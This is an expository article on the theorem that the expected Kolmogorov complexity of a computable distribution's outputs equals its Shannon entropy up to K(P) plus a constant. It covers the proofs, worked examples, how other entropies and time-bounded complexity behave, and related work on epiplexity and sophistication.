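# Expected Kolmogorov complexity and Shannon entropy: the theorem that links them

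## Two measures of information, 1948 to 1974

If a computer program can calculate a probability distribution, then the average length of the shortest programs that print its outcomes differs from the distribution's Shannon entropy by at most the length of the shortest program that calculates the distribution, plus a constant.

The theorem links two theories that measure information as the length of a description in bits. Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948 to work out how many bits a sender needs, on average, to transmit messages from a source with known probabilities. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently studied the shortest computer program that prints one particular string, which can be defined without probabilities. A string here is a finite sequence of 0s and 1s, and all logarithms are to base 2.

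### Entropy and the best code

In Shannon's setting, the sender and receiver agree on a code before the message is known. Shannon set aside the meaning of messages in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". The system has to work for every message the source might produce, so only their probabilities matter.

Suppose the source produces message x with probability P(x). The surprisal of x is log 1/P(x): 1 bit for an outcome with probability 1/2, 3 bits for one with probability 1/8. The entropy of the source is its average surprisal:

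H(P) = Σ P(x) log 1/P(x)

Entropy is zero when one message is certain, and with n possible messages it reaches its maximum, log n, when all are equally likely. Shannon showed that, apart from the choice of unit, no other formula meets three conditions: it varies continuously with the probabilities, it grows with the number of equally likely messages, and it gives a consistent total when one choice is broken down into two successive ones. He put little weight on this derivation and wrote that the "real justification" of the definition would lie in its implications. The implication that matters here concerns codes.

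A code assigns a string of bits, the codeword, to each message. If codewords follow one another without gaps, the receiver can lose track: 0000 might be 00 and 00, or 0 and 000. A prefix code removes the ambiguity, because no codeword begins another and the receiver always knows where each one ends. The price is that short codewords use up room. A prefix code with codeword lengths l₁, l₂, l₃ and so on exists exactly when

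2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + 2^(−l₃) + … ≤ 1

For every prefix code, the sum of 2^(−l) over the lengths l of its codewords is at most 1. This is the Kraft inequality, and the introductory post *Algorithmic Information Theory (Interestingness Part 1)* (2025) gives a short proof. Each codeword corresponds to the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansions start with that codeword. A codeword of length l gets an interval of width 2^(−l). Since no codeword begins another, the intervals cannot overlap, so their widths add up to at most 1.

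Shannon's noiseless coding theorem, which ignores transmission errors, places the average length of the best prefix code for P between H(P) and H(P) + 1. A code stays under the upper limit if each codeword's length is the message's surprisal, rounded up to a whole number. Such a code exists because 2^(−length) never exceeds P(x) and the probabilities sum to 1, so the lengths satisfy the Kraft inequality. The rounding adds less than one bit. For the lower limit, the codeword lengths of any prefix code equal the surprisals the messages would have if their probabilities were 2^(−length). These substitute probabilities sum to at most 1, and a standard inequality shows that the average surprisal they give, weighted by P, is at least H(P).

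Shannon's own example is a source of four letters:

| Letter | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Two-bit code | Best code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 00 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | 01 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 | 10 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 | 11 | 111 |
| Average | | 1.75 | 2 bits | 1.75 bits |

The best code's average length equals the entropy because every probability is a power of one half, so no surprisal needs rounding to a whole number of bits. For other sources, the sender can encode N letters at a time, which spreads the rounding loss over the block and limits it to at most 1/N of a bit per letter.

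All of this assumes that the sender knows P. If the source had the same four probabilities in reverse order, the best code above would use an average of 2.625 bits per letter, which is worse than the plain two-bit code. Kolmogorov complexity amounts to a code that nobody has to fit to a distribution.

### The shortest program

Solomonoff came to the idea through inductive inference, the problem of predicting from past data. Kolmogorov wanted to measure the information and randomness in an individual object (Gács, 2021, *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*).

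The Kolmogorov complexity of x, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed reference machine print x and halt. The reference machine is a prefix machine, which means that its halting programs are self-delimiting (none is the beginning of another). It is also universal, which means that it can simulate any other prefix machine from a description of that machine. Kolmogorov's 1965 definition lacked the prefix condition, which entered the theory in the 1970s. Under this condition, the shortest programs for all strings form a prefix code, so the Kraft inequality applies to K.

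A very short program can print a million zeros. It needs only a fixed instruction to print zeros and the count, 1,000,000, which takes about 30 bits in self-delimiting form. A program for the first million binary digits of π is about as short, since a fixed routine computes them. A program can always contain the string itself and its length, so the complexity of an n-bit string is never much above n + 2 log n. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

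Changing the reference machine changes K by at most a constant. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) explains this using programming languages. A Java-to-LISP compiler written in LISP, followed by the shortest Java program for x, is a LISP program for x. It is longer than the Java program by the length of the compiler. A compiler in the other direction gives the opposite bound, so the two complexities differ by at most a constant that depends on the languages but not on x.

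This constant hardly matters for long strings, but it can account for a short string's entire complexity. Gács notes that for any string, some legitimate machine gives it a complexity of 0 under Kolmogorov's original definition, since a designer can build the string into the machine. Universality alone does not guarantee the constant bound. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, describes a machine that runs a program only when the program appears twice in a row. This machine can simulate every other machine, but it doubles every complexity. The constant bound holds between optimal machines, which are those that no other machine beats by more than a fixed number of bits.

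No program can compute K for every string. If one could, another program could go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is at least m. That program would be about 2 log m + c bits long, where the 2 log m bits specify m and c is a constant. But the string it prints has no program shorter than m bits, so m could be no larger than about 2 log m + c, which is false for large enough m.

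A program can approach K(x) from above by running all programs up to a certain length in parallel and recording the shortest that has printed x so far. The estimate eventually reaches K(x). But some programs run forever, and no general method identifies them, so one can never rule out that a shorter program will still print x and halt. The theorem does not require a way to compute K, because it concerns the average of values that are well defined whether or not anyone can find them.

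A probability distribution P also has a complexity, K(P), which is the length of the shortest program that takes a string x and a desired precision and returns P(x) to that precision. P is computable if such a program exists. Nearly every distribution a statistician would write down is computable, including every Markov chain with rational parameters (in a Markov chain, the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of earlier ones). Many computable distributions have short programs. For n independent tosses of a coin whose bias is a simple fraction, the program needs only the fraction, n and a fixed formula, so K(P) grows no faster than log n.

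### The universal distribution

Complexities convert into weights in the same way as codeword lengths do. The universal distribution gives each string the weight

m(x) = 2^(−K(x))

By the Kraft inequality these weights sum to at most 1, so m is like a probability distribution with some of the probability missing. It heavily favours simple strings. Up to a constant factor, a million zeros get a weight of at least 2^(−30), while a typical record of a million coin tosses gets no more than about 2^(−1,000,000). Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, call m "a rigorous form of Occam's razor".

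The proof of the theorem needs two facts about m. One is that m never falls far below any computable distribution. For every computable P and every string x,

m(x) ≥ P(x) / 2^(K(P) + O(1))

where O(1) stands for a constant that depends only on the reference machine. If P has a program of 100 bits, m may give x less weight than P does, but by a factor of at most 2^100 times a constant. That is an enormous factor. It is the same for every x, however long, and after a logarithm it is just 100 bits plus a constant.

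Vitányi (2012) shows how to derive such a bound in *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability*. He lists all the distributions that programs can approximate from below, including every computable one, and mixes them, giving the jth distribution a weight of roughly 2^(−K(j)). For each P on the list, the mixture therefore assigns x at least P(x) times the weight of P. The other fact, the coding theorem, connects this mixture with the lengths of shortest programs.

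If the reference machine reads random bits from a fair coin, it runs a given program of length l with probability 2^(−l). The probability that it prints x is the sum of these weights over all programs for x. The sum is finite only because the programs are self-delimiting; over the halting programs of an ordinary universal machine, as Vitányi points out, it diverges. The shortest program alone contributes 2^(−K(x)). By the coding theorem, the total weight of all programs that print x is at most a constant factor larger than this. For example, 1,024 programs of 110 bits together weigh as much as one program of 100 bits, so a string with that many 110-bit programs must also have a program of at most 100 bits plus a constant. Leonid Levin published the result in 1974, and *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* also credits independent work by Chaitin, who in turn acknowledged Nicholas Pippenger.

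The proof turns total weight back into a code. An algorithm runs all programs in parallel and keeps a running total for each string, adding 2^(−l) whenever a program of length l halts and prints it. Each time the total for x reaches a new power of one half, 2^(−k), the algorithm reserves a codeword of k + 1 bits for x. The codewords for x never take up more room than its total weight, so there is enough for every string, and the shortest codeword for x is less than 2 bits longer than the logarithm of 1 over that weight. One fixed machine can repeat the procedure to decode the codewords, and the reference machine can simulate that decoder with a constant number of extra bits.

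Definitions of m vary. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), for instance, defines m(x) as the total weight of all programs for x instead of the weight of the shortest. By the coding theorem, this choice changes m only by a constant factor, and so does a change of reference machine.

The constant is probably not small. The decoder in the proof is complicated, and Vitányi, in his 2020 survey, estimates that describing it takes much more than 100 bits. He makes this point to criticize experiments that estimate the complexity of very short strings from how often small machines print them. Those complexity values are below about 20 bits, so the constant is likely to be much larger than they are. The theorem about entropy has the same problem, because its constant depends on the lengths of the programs that both facts about m rely on.

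### Sources and single strings

Little in the two definitions suggests that they should agree. Entropy is a property of a source and depends only on the probabilities of its messages, so replacing every message with a different one leaves the entropy unchanged if the probabilities stay the same. K(x) describes a single string, regardless of whether it came from coin tosses, a novelist or a calculation of π. Kolmogorov thought the probabilistic definition suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but he saw no clear way to apply it to the information in a novel.

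The two measures can differ widely on individual messages. A source that emits every string of n bits with equal probability has an entropy of n bits, and the best code for it uses n bits for each string, including the string of n zeros. Grünwald and Vitányi observe that this string can be described in about log n bits.

The contrast is greater for a source with only two possible messages. Its entropy is at most 1 bit, because a receiver that already has both messages needs only one bit to tell which was sent. But the messages can be arbitrarily complex. If each is a typical string of a million random bits, the average complexity of the source's output is about a million bits. The theorem still applies, so its additive term must be about a million bits for this source.

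## The theorem and its proof, 1978 to 2008

### Complexity when the length is known

Leung-Yan-Cheong and Cover (1978), in *Some Equivalences Between Shannon Entropy and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that average complexity stays within a constant of entropy for strings of every length. Their theorem concerns a source that emits one bit after another, where a program can compute the probability of every finite string. Write Pₙ for the distribution of the first n bits. Then there is a constant c, the same for all n, such that

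H(Pₙ) ≤ Σ Pₙ(x) K(x | n) ≤ H(Pₙ) + c

Here K(x | n) is a conditional complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine receives n as free input. (Strictly, the 1978 version supplies a shortest program for n, which carries slightly more information than n itself.)

The lower limit is Shannon's bound for prefix codes, which applies because the shortest programs for the n-bit strings form such a code. The proof of the upper limit uses a machine that converts coin tosses into the output of the source. The interval from 0 to 1 is divided into segments, one for each n-bit string in alphabetical order, and the segment for x has width Pₙ(x). The machine reads random bits as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1 while it computes the segment boundaries with increasing precision. Once the number certainly lies inside one segment, the machine prints that segment's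 string and halts. It therefore prints x with probability exactly Pₙ(x), and it runs forever only if the number falls on a boundary, which has probability zero. The reference machine can simulate this one, so the universal distribution gives x at least a fixed fraction of Pₙ(x), and by the coding theorem x has a program about as short as its surprisal.

Leonid Levin had already announced a related result, but Leung-Yan-Cheong and Cover remark that its proof had not appeared. Zvonkin and Levin (1970), in *The complexity of finite objects*, state it for ergodic stationary sources, roughly those whose long-run averages are the same on almost every run. With probability one, the complexity per symbol tends to the entropy per symbol. They prove only the case of independent trials, which they credit to Kolmogorov. This kind of limit allows the total difference between complexity and entropy to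 grow, as long as it grows more slowly than n, whereas the 1978 theorem bounds the average difference at every n.

### Why the programs must be self-delimiting

Most of the 1978 paper is about codes without the prefix condition. A one-to-one code only has to give each message its own codeword. To make the average length as short as possible, the codewords 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on are assigned to the messages from most to least probable. For Shannon's four letters, A and B get one bit each and C and D get two, so the average is 1.25 bits, although the entropy is 1.75. Such a code works only if the receiver can learn where the codeword ends from something other than the bits themselves, and the average length doesn't include that information.

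Leung-Yan-Cheong and Cover show that the saving is small. Adding at most 2 log(l + 1) bits to each codeword of length l leaves enough room for a prefix code. If the best one-to-one code has an average length of L, the longer code averages at most L + 2 log(L + 1) bits, and no prefix code can average less than H. It follows that L is at least H − 2 log(H + 2). A more economical conversion reduces the possible saving to log(H + 1) plus much smaller terms. *Single-shot lossy compression* (2026) gives a current version of the bounds:

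H − log(H + 1) − log e ≤ L ≤ H

At an entropy of 1,000 bits, the saving is at most 11.4 bits. The saving comes close to log H for some sources, such as those with many messages, where the ith most likely message has a probability proportional to 1/(i + 2). *Refinements and Generalizations of the Shannon Lower Bound* (2025) puts the saving per symbol on the order of (log n)/n for a block of n symbols, which approaches zero as n grows.

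Kolmogorov's original complexity, which lacked the prefix condition, behaves like a one-to-one code, so its average can fall below the entropy by about log H. With self-delimiting programs, the average never falls below the entropy, so the theorem's lower bound needs no correction term.

### The general theorem and its proof

The 1978 theorem supplies n for free and leaves open what c contains. Grünwald and Vitányi treat the general relation in three surveys, *Kolmogorov complexity and information theory* (2003), *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, first written in 2004, and *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2008). For every computable distribution P on binary strings,

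0 ≤ Σ P(x) K(x) − H(P) ≤ K(P) + O(1)

The 2008 survey takes the theorem from Ming Li and Vitányi's 1997 textbook, *An Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*. Reimann's *Information vs Dimension* (2020) credits an earlier survey, *Kolmogorov's Contributions to Information Theory and Algorithmic Complexity* (Cover, Gacs and Gray, 1989). It also adds the condition that H(P) is finite. If H(P) is infinite, so is the average complexity, and the difference between them is undefined.

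For the lower half, it is enough that the shortest programs form a prefix code, whose average length cannot be less than H(P). The way Reimann proves Shannon's limit also gives an exact expression for the gap. Let Z be the sum of 2^(−K(x)) over all strings, which is at most 1, and let M(x) = m(x)/Z, so that M is the universal distribution scaled up to a total of 1. Then

Σ P(x) K(x) − H(P) = Σ P(x) log (P(x)/M(x)) + log 1/Z

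The sum on the right is the relative entropy of P with respect to M, the average number of extra bits that an ideal code for M uses on messages from P. Neither this sum nor the last term is ever negative, and the last term depends only on the reference machine. Apart from that fixed amount, the gap measures how far P is from the universal distribution.

The proof of the upper half builds a program for x from a fixed set of instructions, followed by a shortest program for P and then a codeword for x. The instructions use the program for P to compute the probabilities of all strings in parallel, with increasing precision. Once P(x) is known to within a factor of two, x can be given a codeword length that is less than two bits above its surprisal and still satisfies the Kraft inequality. Rounding the surprisal up to the exact whole number may be impossible, because a program that only approximates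 P(x) may never determine whether it equals 1/8 or is slightly less. The lengths do not arrive in sorted order, but Levin, Claus-Peter Schnorr and Chaitin independently found a way to assign codewords in any order. To decode, the machine repeats the procedure until it assigns the codeword contained in the program, then prints the matching string.

Adding up the three parts gives, for every x with positive probability,

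K(x) ≤ log 1/P(x) + K(P) + O(1)

The surprisal averages to H(P) over P, and the other two terms do not depend on x. Averaging both sides therefore gives the theorem's upper bound.

Grünwald and Vitányi give a shorter proof in the 2004 survey, combining the coding theorem with the lower bound on m(x) in terms of P(x). Their proof has log m(x) where it should have log 1/m(x). The survey states the coding theorem with the correct sign just before, so this is a misprint and does not affect the theorem.

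### How large the additive term is

Suppose a distribution P produces one particular string of 1,000 random bits with probability 1. Its entropy is 0, but its expected complexity is the complexity of that string, about 1,000 bits. The theorem still holds because K(P) is also about 1,000 bits. Adding a short routine that searches all strings for the one with probability 1 turns a program for P into a program for the string.

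If a coin lands heads with probability 1/4, each toss has an entropy of 0.811278 bits, so the record of a million tosses has an entropy of about 811,278 bits. A program for this distribution must specify the number of tosses n, which takes about log n + 2 log log n + 1 bits in the standard self-delimiting code, or roughly 30 bits for a million tosses. The average complexity of the record is therefore at least about 811,278 bits and at most about 811,308 bits plus a constant that covers the bias, the formula and the decoding instructions. Even if that constant were 10,000 bits, it would raise the upper bound by little more than 1 percent.

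The theorem is often summarized as "expected complexity equals entropy up to a constant", which is correct for one fixed P because K(P) is then a fixed number. Along a family of distributions, K(P) can grow. For n tosses of the biased coin, it grows like log n, which is negligible beside an entropy proportional to n. For distributions that are certain to produce one random n-bit string, K(P) grows like n while the entropy stays at 0.

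The same account explains the 1978 constant. If P now stands for a whole source that emits bits one after another, a program for P and a description of n together determine Pₙ, so K(Pₙ) is at most K(P) + K(n) + O(1). Supplying n removes the K(n) term and leaves K(P) + O(1), which does not depend on n.

K(P) is only an upper limit on the gap, which can be far smaller. Suppose a coin's bias is a number with a million random binary digits, and someone tosses the coin 100 times. Computing the probabilities to any requested precision requires all the digits, so K(P) is about a million bits. But every record of 100 tosses has a program of roughly 113 bits plus a constant, so the gap cannot exceed that length.

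### What the gap measures

If the machine receives P as free input, K(P) drops out of the theorem. Writing K(x | P) for the complexity of x given P, Grünwald and Vitányi show that

0 ≤ Σ P(x) K(x | P) − H(P) ≤ O(1)

The constant is the same for every P. The proof is the earlier one without its middle part. A fixed program builds a code from the probabilities it receives, and the lower bound again follows from the prefix condition. P does not have to be computable here, because the machine can look up the probabilities in a table instead of calculating them.

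The conditional form makes it possible to work out exactly what the gap consists of. The following is a derivation from Grünwald and Vitányi's results. Let q be a shortest program for P. A machine that receives q can compute P, so the average of K(x | q) is also H(P) up to a constant. Subtracting it from the average of K(x) gives

Σ P(x) K(x) − H(P) = Σ P(x) [K(x) − K(x | q)] + O(1)

The expression in square brackets is the number of bits that knowing P saves in describing x. In algorithmic information theory this quantity is the mutual information between x and q, and a theorem that Grünwald and Vitányi credit to Gács (1974) makes it symmetric up to a constant. Knowing q saves as many bits in describing x as knowing x saves in describing q. (The symmetric version supplies a shortest program for each string instead of the string itself. For q this changes nothing beyond a constant, because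 q is already a shortest program and hardly compresses further.) If x* is a shortest program for x, then

Σ P(x) K(x) − H(P) = K(P) − Σ P(x) K(q | x*) + O(1)

So the gap is, up to a constant, the average information that one sample carries about its distribution P. It cannot exceed K(P) by more than a constant, because a sample cannot carry more information about P than P contains.

This explains the examples. The 1,000-bit string contains all the information about its distribution, so the gap is all of K(P). A record of a million tosses contains the number of tosses, which accounts for the 30 bits. A hundred tosses of the coin with the million-digit bias are enough to estimate only the first few digits of that bias, so the gap includes almost none of K(P).

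In an intermediate case, a sample reveals a fixed share of the information in a complex distribution. Suppose a string r of a million bits is chosen at random and then kept fixed, and the source prints r with each bit flipped independently with probability 1/4. Given r, the entropy is the same as for the biased coin. But averaged over all choices of r, every output string is equally likely, so for nearly every r the average complexity is about a million bits. The average complexity therefore exceeds the entropy by about 188,722 bits, or 0.189 bits for each bit of r. This is the amount of information that gets through when random bits are sent over a channel that flips each one with probability 1/4.

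| Distribution | Entropy | Average complexity | Gap | K(P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed random string of 1,000 bits | 0 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| A million tosses, bias 1/4 | 811,278 | at most about 811,308 | at most about 30 | at most about 30 |
| A fixed random string of a million bits, each bit flipped with probability 1/4 | 811,278 | about 1,000,000 | about 188,722 | about 1,000,000 |

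All figures are in bits and leave out constants that depend on the reference machine.

### One code for every source

The correspondence between strings and their shortest programs is a single code for all sources, which Gács calls "a sort of universal code". The theorem implies that its average length exceeds that of the best code for any computable distribution P by at most K(P) plus a constant. For n tosses of a coin with a simple bias, the total excess is on the order of log n bits, so the excess per toss tends to zero as n grows.

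Practical compressors also produce longer output when the source is unknown, and the excess can be large for short files. For codes designed for sources with unknown parameters, *Universal Compression with Side Information from a Correlated Source* (2019) gives a compressed length of around 2.25 times the entropy for 32-kilobyte sequences with an entropy of 1 bit per byte. Dropping the prefix condition barely changes this figure.

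Nobody can use the code of shortest programs, because no program can find the shortest program for every string. No computable code has the same guarantee. For any computable prefix code and any length n, the Kraft inequality implies that at least one n-bit string has a codeword of n bits or more. A program that contains the encoder and n can search for the first such string. The distribution that always produces this string has an entropy of 0, and the distribution's complexity is at most log n + 2 log log n plus a constant for the encoder. If n is a million, the computable code uses at least a million bits to encode the string, while the shortest program needs about 30 bits plus that constant.

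## What the theorem does not cover

### Single strings

The theorem bounds an average, and a single string's complexity can be far from its surprisal. For example, a long string of zeros has low complexity but high surprisal under fair coin tosses.

Large differences occur in one direction only. The bound behind the theorem's upper half holds for every x, so no string's complexity exceeds its surprisal by more than K(P) plus a constant. There is no such limit on how far complexity can fall below surprisal, but the Kraft inequality makes large shortfalls rare. Let s(x) = log 1/P(x) − K(x) be the shortfall of x. Then P(x) · 2^(s(x)) equals 2^(−K(x)), and summing over all x with positive probability gives

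Σ P(x) 2^(s(x)) = Σ 2^(−K(x)) ≤ 1

The average of 2^(s(x)) is therefore at most 1. Strings with a shortfall of at least k bits have a total probability of at most 2^(−k), because otherwise they alone would push the average above 1. So for any source, a shortfall of 20 bits or more has a probability of less than one in a million.

A sample from a simple source therefore almost always has a complexity close to its own surprisal. How close the complexity is to the entropy depends on how much the surprisal varies. For a million tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/4, the entropy is about 811,278 bits and the surprisal has a standard deviation of about 686 bits. Nearly every sequence of tosses has a complexity within half a percent of the entropy, apart from constants.

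For other sources, the complexity of a typical output is far from the average. Suppose a source emits n zeros with probability 1/2 and otherwise picks uniformly at random from the n-bit strings that start with 1. Its entropy is (n + 1)/2, or 500.5 bits for n = 1,000. But half the time its output has a complexity of about log n, and nearly all its other outputs have a complexity of about n.

A large shortfall is also evidence that a string did not come from P. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, measure this evidence by the randomness deficiency, log 1/P(x) − K(x | P), which is the shortfall when the machine receives P as free input. They prove that the deficiency is a universal test, meaning that it is at least as large, minus a constant, as any score that a program can approximate from below and for which the average of 2^score is at most 1 under every P. Tests for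 too many ones or for alternating digits can take this form, so a string that fails one of them badly also has a large deficiency. This explains why a million zeros are a reason to doubt that a coin is fair, even though a fair coin is equally likely to produce any other sequence of that length.

### Other entropies

Shannon entropy belongs to two larger families, which Alfréd Rényi and Constantino Tsallis introduced. For a positive number α other than 1, called the order, their entropies are

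Rényi: R(P) = log (Σ P(x)^α) / (1 − α)

Tsallis: T(P) = (1 − Σ P(x)^α) / (α − 1)

Both approach Shannon entropy as α approaches 1, although the Tsallis version gives it in units based on natural logarithms. Raising α gives more influence to likely outcomes and less to unlikely ones.

Teixeira, Matos and colleagues (2009), in *Entropy Measures vs. Algorithmic Information*, asked whether the theorem holds for Rényi entropy too. It does not, and the journal version, *Entropy Measures vs. Kolmogorov Complexity* (2011), extends the negative answer to Tsallis entropy. Only order 1, Shannon's case, satisfies both halves of the theorem for every computable distribution. The counterexample is the source above that emits n zeros half the time. For n = 1,000, the formulas give:

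| Entropy | Order 1/2 | Order 1 (Shannon) | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi | 998 | 500.5 | 2 |
| Tsallis | about 2^500 | – | 0.75 |

The average complexity of this source is at least 500.5 bits and exceeds that by at most about 18 bits plus a constant. It is far above both entropies of order 2 and far below both entropies of order 1/2. The relation fails for these orders however large the constant is, because the differences grow at least in proportion to n, while K(P) grows only like log n.

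Only one of the theorem's two bounds carries over to Rényi entropy on each side of order 1, because Rényi entropy never increases as its order α increases. (The 2009 paper prints this ordering backwards, and the 2011 version corrects it.) Above order 1, the average complexity still cannot be less than the Rényi entropy, but it can exceed that entropy by much more than K(P). Below order 1, the average complexity cannot exceed the Rényi entropy by more than K(P) plus a constant, but it can be far less than that entropy. If all possible outcomes are equally likely, Rényi entropy is the same at every order, so the whole theorem holds.

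The distinction matters in cryptography, where security often depends on how easily an attacker can guess a secret. As α grows without limit, Rényi entropy approaches the min-entropy, which is the surprisal of the most likely outcome. The source in the table has an average complexity of about 500 bits, but its min-entropy is only 1 bit, because an attacker who guesses "all zeros" is right half the time.

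### Computing time

K(x) counts the length of a program but not how long it runs. The time-bounded complexity Kᵗ(x) counts only programs that print x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x. Teixeira and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for it, under a condition on the cumulative distribution P\*. For each n-bit string x, P\*(x) is the total probability of x and all strings before it in alphabetical order. If a program can compute P\* in time t(n), then

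0 ≤ Σ P(x) Kᵀ(x) − H(P) ≤ Kᵀ(P\*)

up to constants, where the larger time limit T is of the order of n · t(n) · log(n · t(n)). The logarithmic factor comes from the 2011 version; the 2009 paper has n · t(n).

*How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) describes the kind of code that makes this possible. The values of P\* divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one per string, and a binary fraction only slightly longer than the surprisal of x is enough to identify the segment for x. A decoder can find x by binary search, which takes about n evaluations of P\*. A fast program for the individual probabilities P(x) would not be enough, because the decoder might have to add up exponentially many of them to locate a segment.

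Teixeira and colleagues present the result as a partial solution to the problem of measuring "computationally accessible information". But the time limit applies only to printing x from its program. Finding that program may take far longer, and that difference is what matters in cryptography.

A pseudorandom generator shows how large the difference can be. This is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one with more than a negligible advantage. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but cryptography relies on them. Suppose one stretches a 256-bit seed to a million bits. It has at most 2^256 possible outputs, so their entropy is at most 256 bits. Their average complexity is at most 256 bits plus the length of a program for the generator and a constant. Their time-bounded complexity is about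 as low, because the generator runs quickly. Yet the output looks like a million random bits to an observer who lacks the seed and has limited computing time, because that observer can predict each bit hardly better than by guessing.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose two measures for such an observer. They consider programs that define a probability distribution Q and can both compute Q(x) and draw samples from Q within a time limit T. For data X from some source, they choose the program that minimizes

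(length of the program) + (average of log 1/Q(X))

The program's length is the *epiplexity* of the source, which is meant to measure the structure that the observer can extract. The average surprisal under Q is the source's *time-bounded entropy*, which is meant to measure the randomness that remains.

Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any polynomial time limit, the n-bit output of a secure generator has time-bounded entropy close to n and epiplexity close to a constant. The proof shows that a good model of the output could be used to break the generator. A distribution Q can assign probability 2^(−(n−k)) or more to at most 2^(n−k) strings, so a truly random string is among them with probability at most 2^(−k). If the generator's outputs were among them noticeably more often, checking Q(x) would distinguish the outputs from random strings. A fast model can therefore save hardly more than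 a bit on average.

In a related result, Fortnow proves that if circuits of size polynomial in n can compute a model's cumulative distribution, and the model fits a generator's output at least as well as the uniform distribution does, then the model must itself be almost uniform. Fit is measured here by the relative entropy of the source with respect to the model.

The argument compares two averages of log 1/Q(x) − n, where Q is now Fortnow's model. The average over the generator's outputs is at most zero, because Q fits them at least as well as the uniform distribution does. The average over truly random strings equals the relative entropy of the uniform distribution with respect to Q, which is never negative. If the averages differed noticeably, computing log 1/Q(x) − n would distinguish the generator's outputs from truly random strings, so both averages must be close to zero. This version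 requires that Q give no string an extremely small probability. Without that condition, Fortnow still shows that Q and the uniform distribution assign almost the same probability to every event.

In the example, a code based on the uniform distribution uses at least 999,744 more bits than an ideal code for the generator's outputs, and no fast model can do noticeably better.

These results limit how long a model may run, but not how hard it may be to find. If the generator always uses the same seed, the source emits a single string, and a short, fast program that contains the seed predicts every bit. The time-bounded entropy is then about zero, even if the source looks random to anyone without the seed. Fortnow gives a similar example with a cipher. A model that contains the key can compute the source's probabilities quickly, but a learner that found this model from the data would have broken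 the cipher.

A time limit also breaks the symmetry of information, which was used earlier to explain the theorem's gap as the information that a sample carries about its distribution. Finzi and colleagues consider a one-way permutation, a permutation of the n-bit strings that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Let X be a random string and Y its image. Predicting X and then Y takes about n bits, because Y is easy to compute from X. Predicting them in the reverse order takes more bits, and for large n the difference exceeds any fixed multiple of log n. Without a time limit, the order changes the total by at most a constant.

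In the same paper, Finzi and colleagues tested the measures on elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. They ran three of the 256 possible rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, and trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the final row from the first. The networks had up to 9 layers, and the estimates are for a test set of 100 million tokens. To estimate epiplexity, they measured how many bits it takes to reproduce a network's training, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to store its weights.

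| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Complex | Medium | High |

Training quickly reached its best result for rule 15 and made no progress for rule 30. For rule 54, the predictions kept improving with more computing time. The first row determines the last under every rule, so the conditional entropy is always zero and Shannon entropy cannot distinguish the three cases.

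The formal definition would not separate the three rules either under any reasonable time limit. Direct simulation takes only 64 × 48 = 3,072 cell updates, so a short, fast program can predict the final row perfectly for all three. The measured differences reflect what these transformers learned, and the best fast program could do much better than they did.

Another experiment in the paper supports this reading. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 54 for 64 steps and let some networks write out every fourth row before the final one. Above a certain computing budget, these networks outperformed the ones that predicted the final row directly, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly. The researchers think the networks had probably learned to simulate the rule.

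### Noise and structure

Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity are both highest for pure noise, such as fair coin tosses. For this reason, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025), in the online notebook *Algorithmic Information Theory*, doubts that Kolmogorov complexity is a useful measure of complexity. Shalizi thinks it would be a good measure of randomness if anyone could calculate it.

An intermediate complexity is not a sign of structure either. A string of n random bits followed by n zeros has a complexity of about half its length, but its only pattern is the block of zeros.

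According to *Meaningful Information*, Kolmogorov proposed in 1974 to separate pattern from noise by describing a string in two parts, a model that captures its regularities and the remaining details. In Grünwald and Vitányi's example of astronomical observations, the model contains the law of gravity and the details are measurement errors.

In one version, the model is a finite set S that contains x. The string is typical of S if it has no description, given S, that is much shorter than its position in a list of the set's members:

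K(x | S) ≥ log |S| − c

Here |S| is the number of members of S and c is a small allowance. The *sophistication* of x is the complexity of the simplest set in which x is typical. This version is called "naive sophistication" and simplifies an earlier definition. For a string of n zeros, the set can contain just that string, which takes about log n bits to describe. For a random n-bit string, it can be the set of all n-bit strings, which is just as simple. For a string whose first half is random and whose second half is all zeros, it can be the set of all strings of that length whose second half is all zeros. All three strings have low sophistication, as they should.

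*Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* (Vereshchagin and Vitányi, 2004) shows how the limit on a model's complexity affects how much of the regularity in x it captures. Very simple models miss some of the regularities. At a certain complexity, a model captures all of them, and the remaining bits of K(x) are noise. Any further complexity only describes that noise, which is a form of overfitting.

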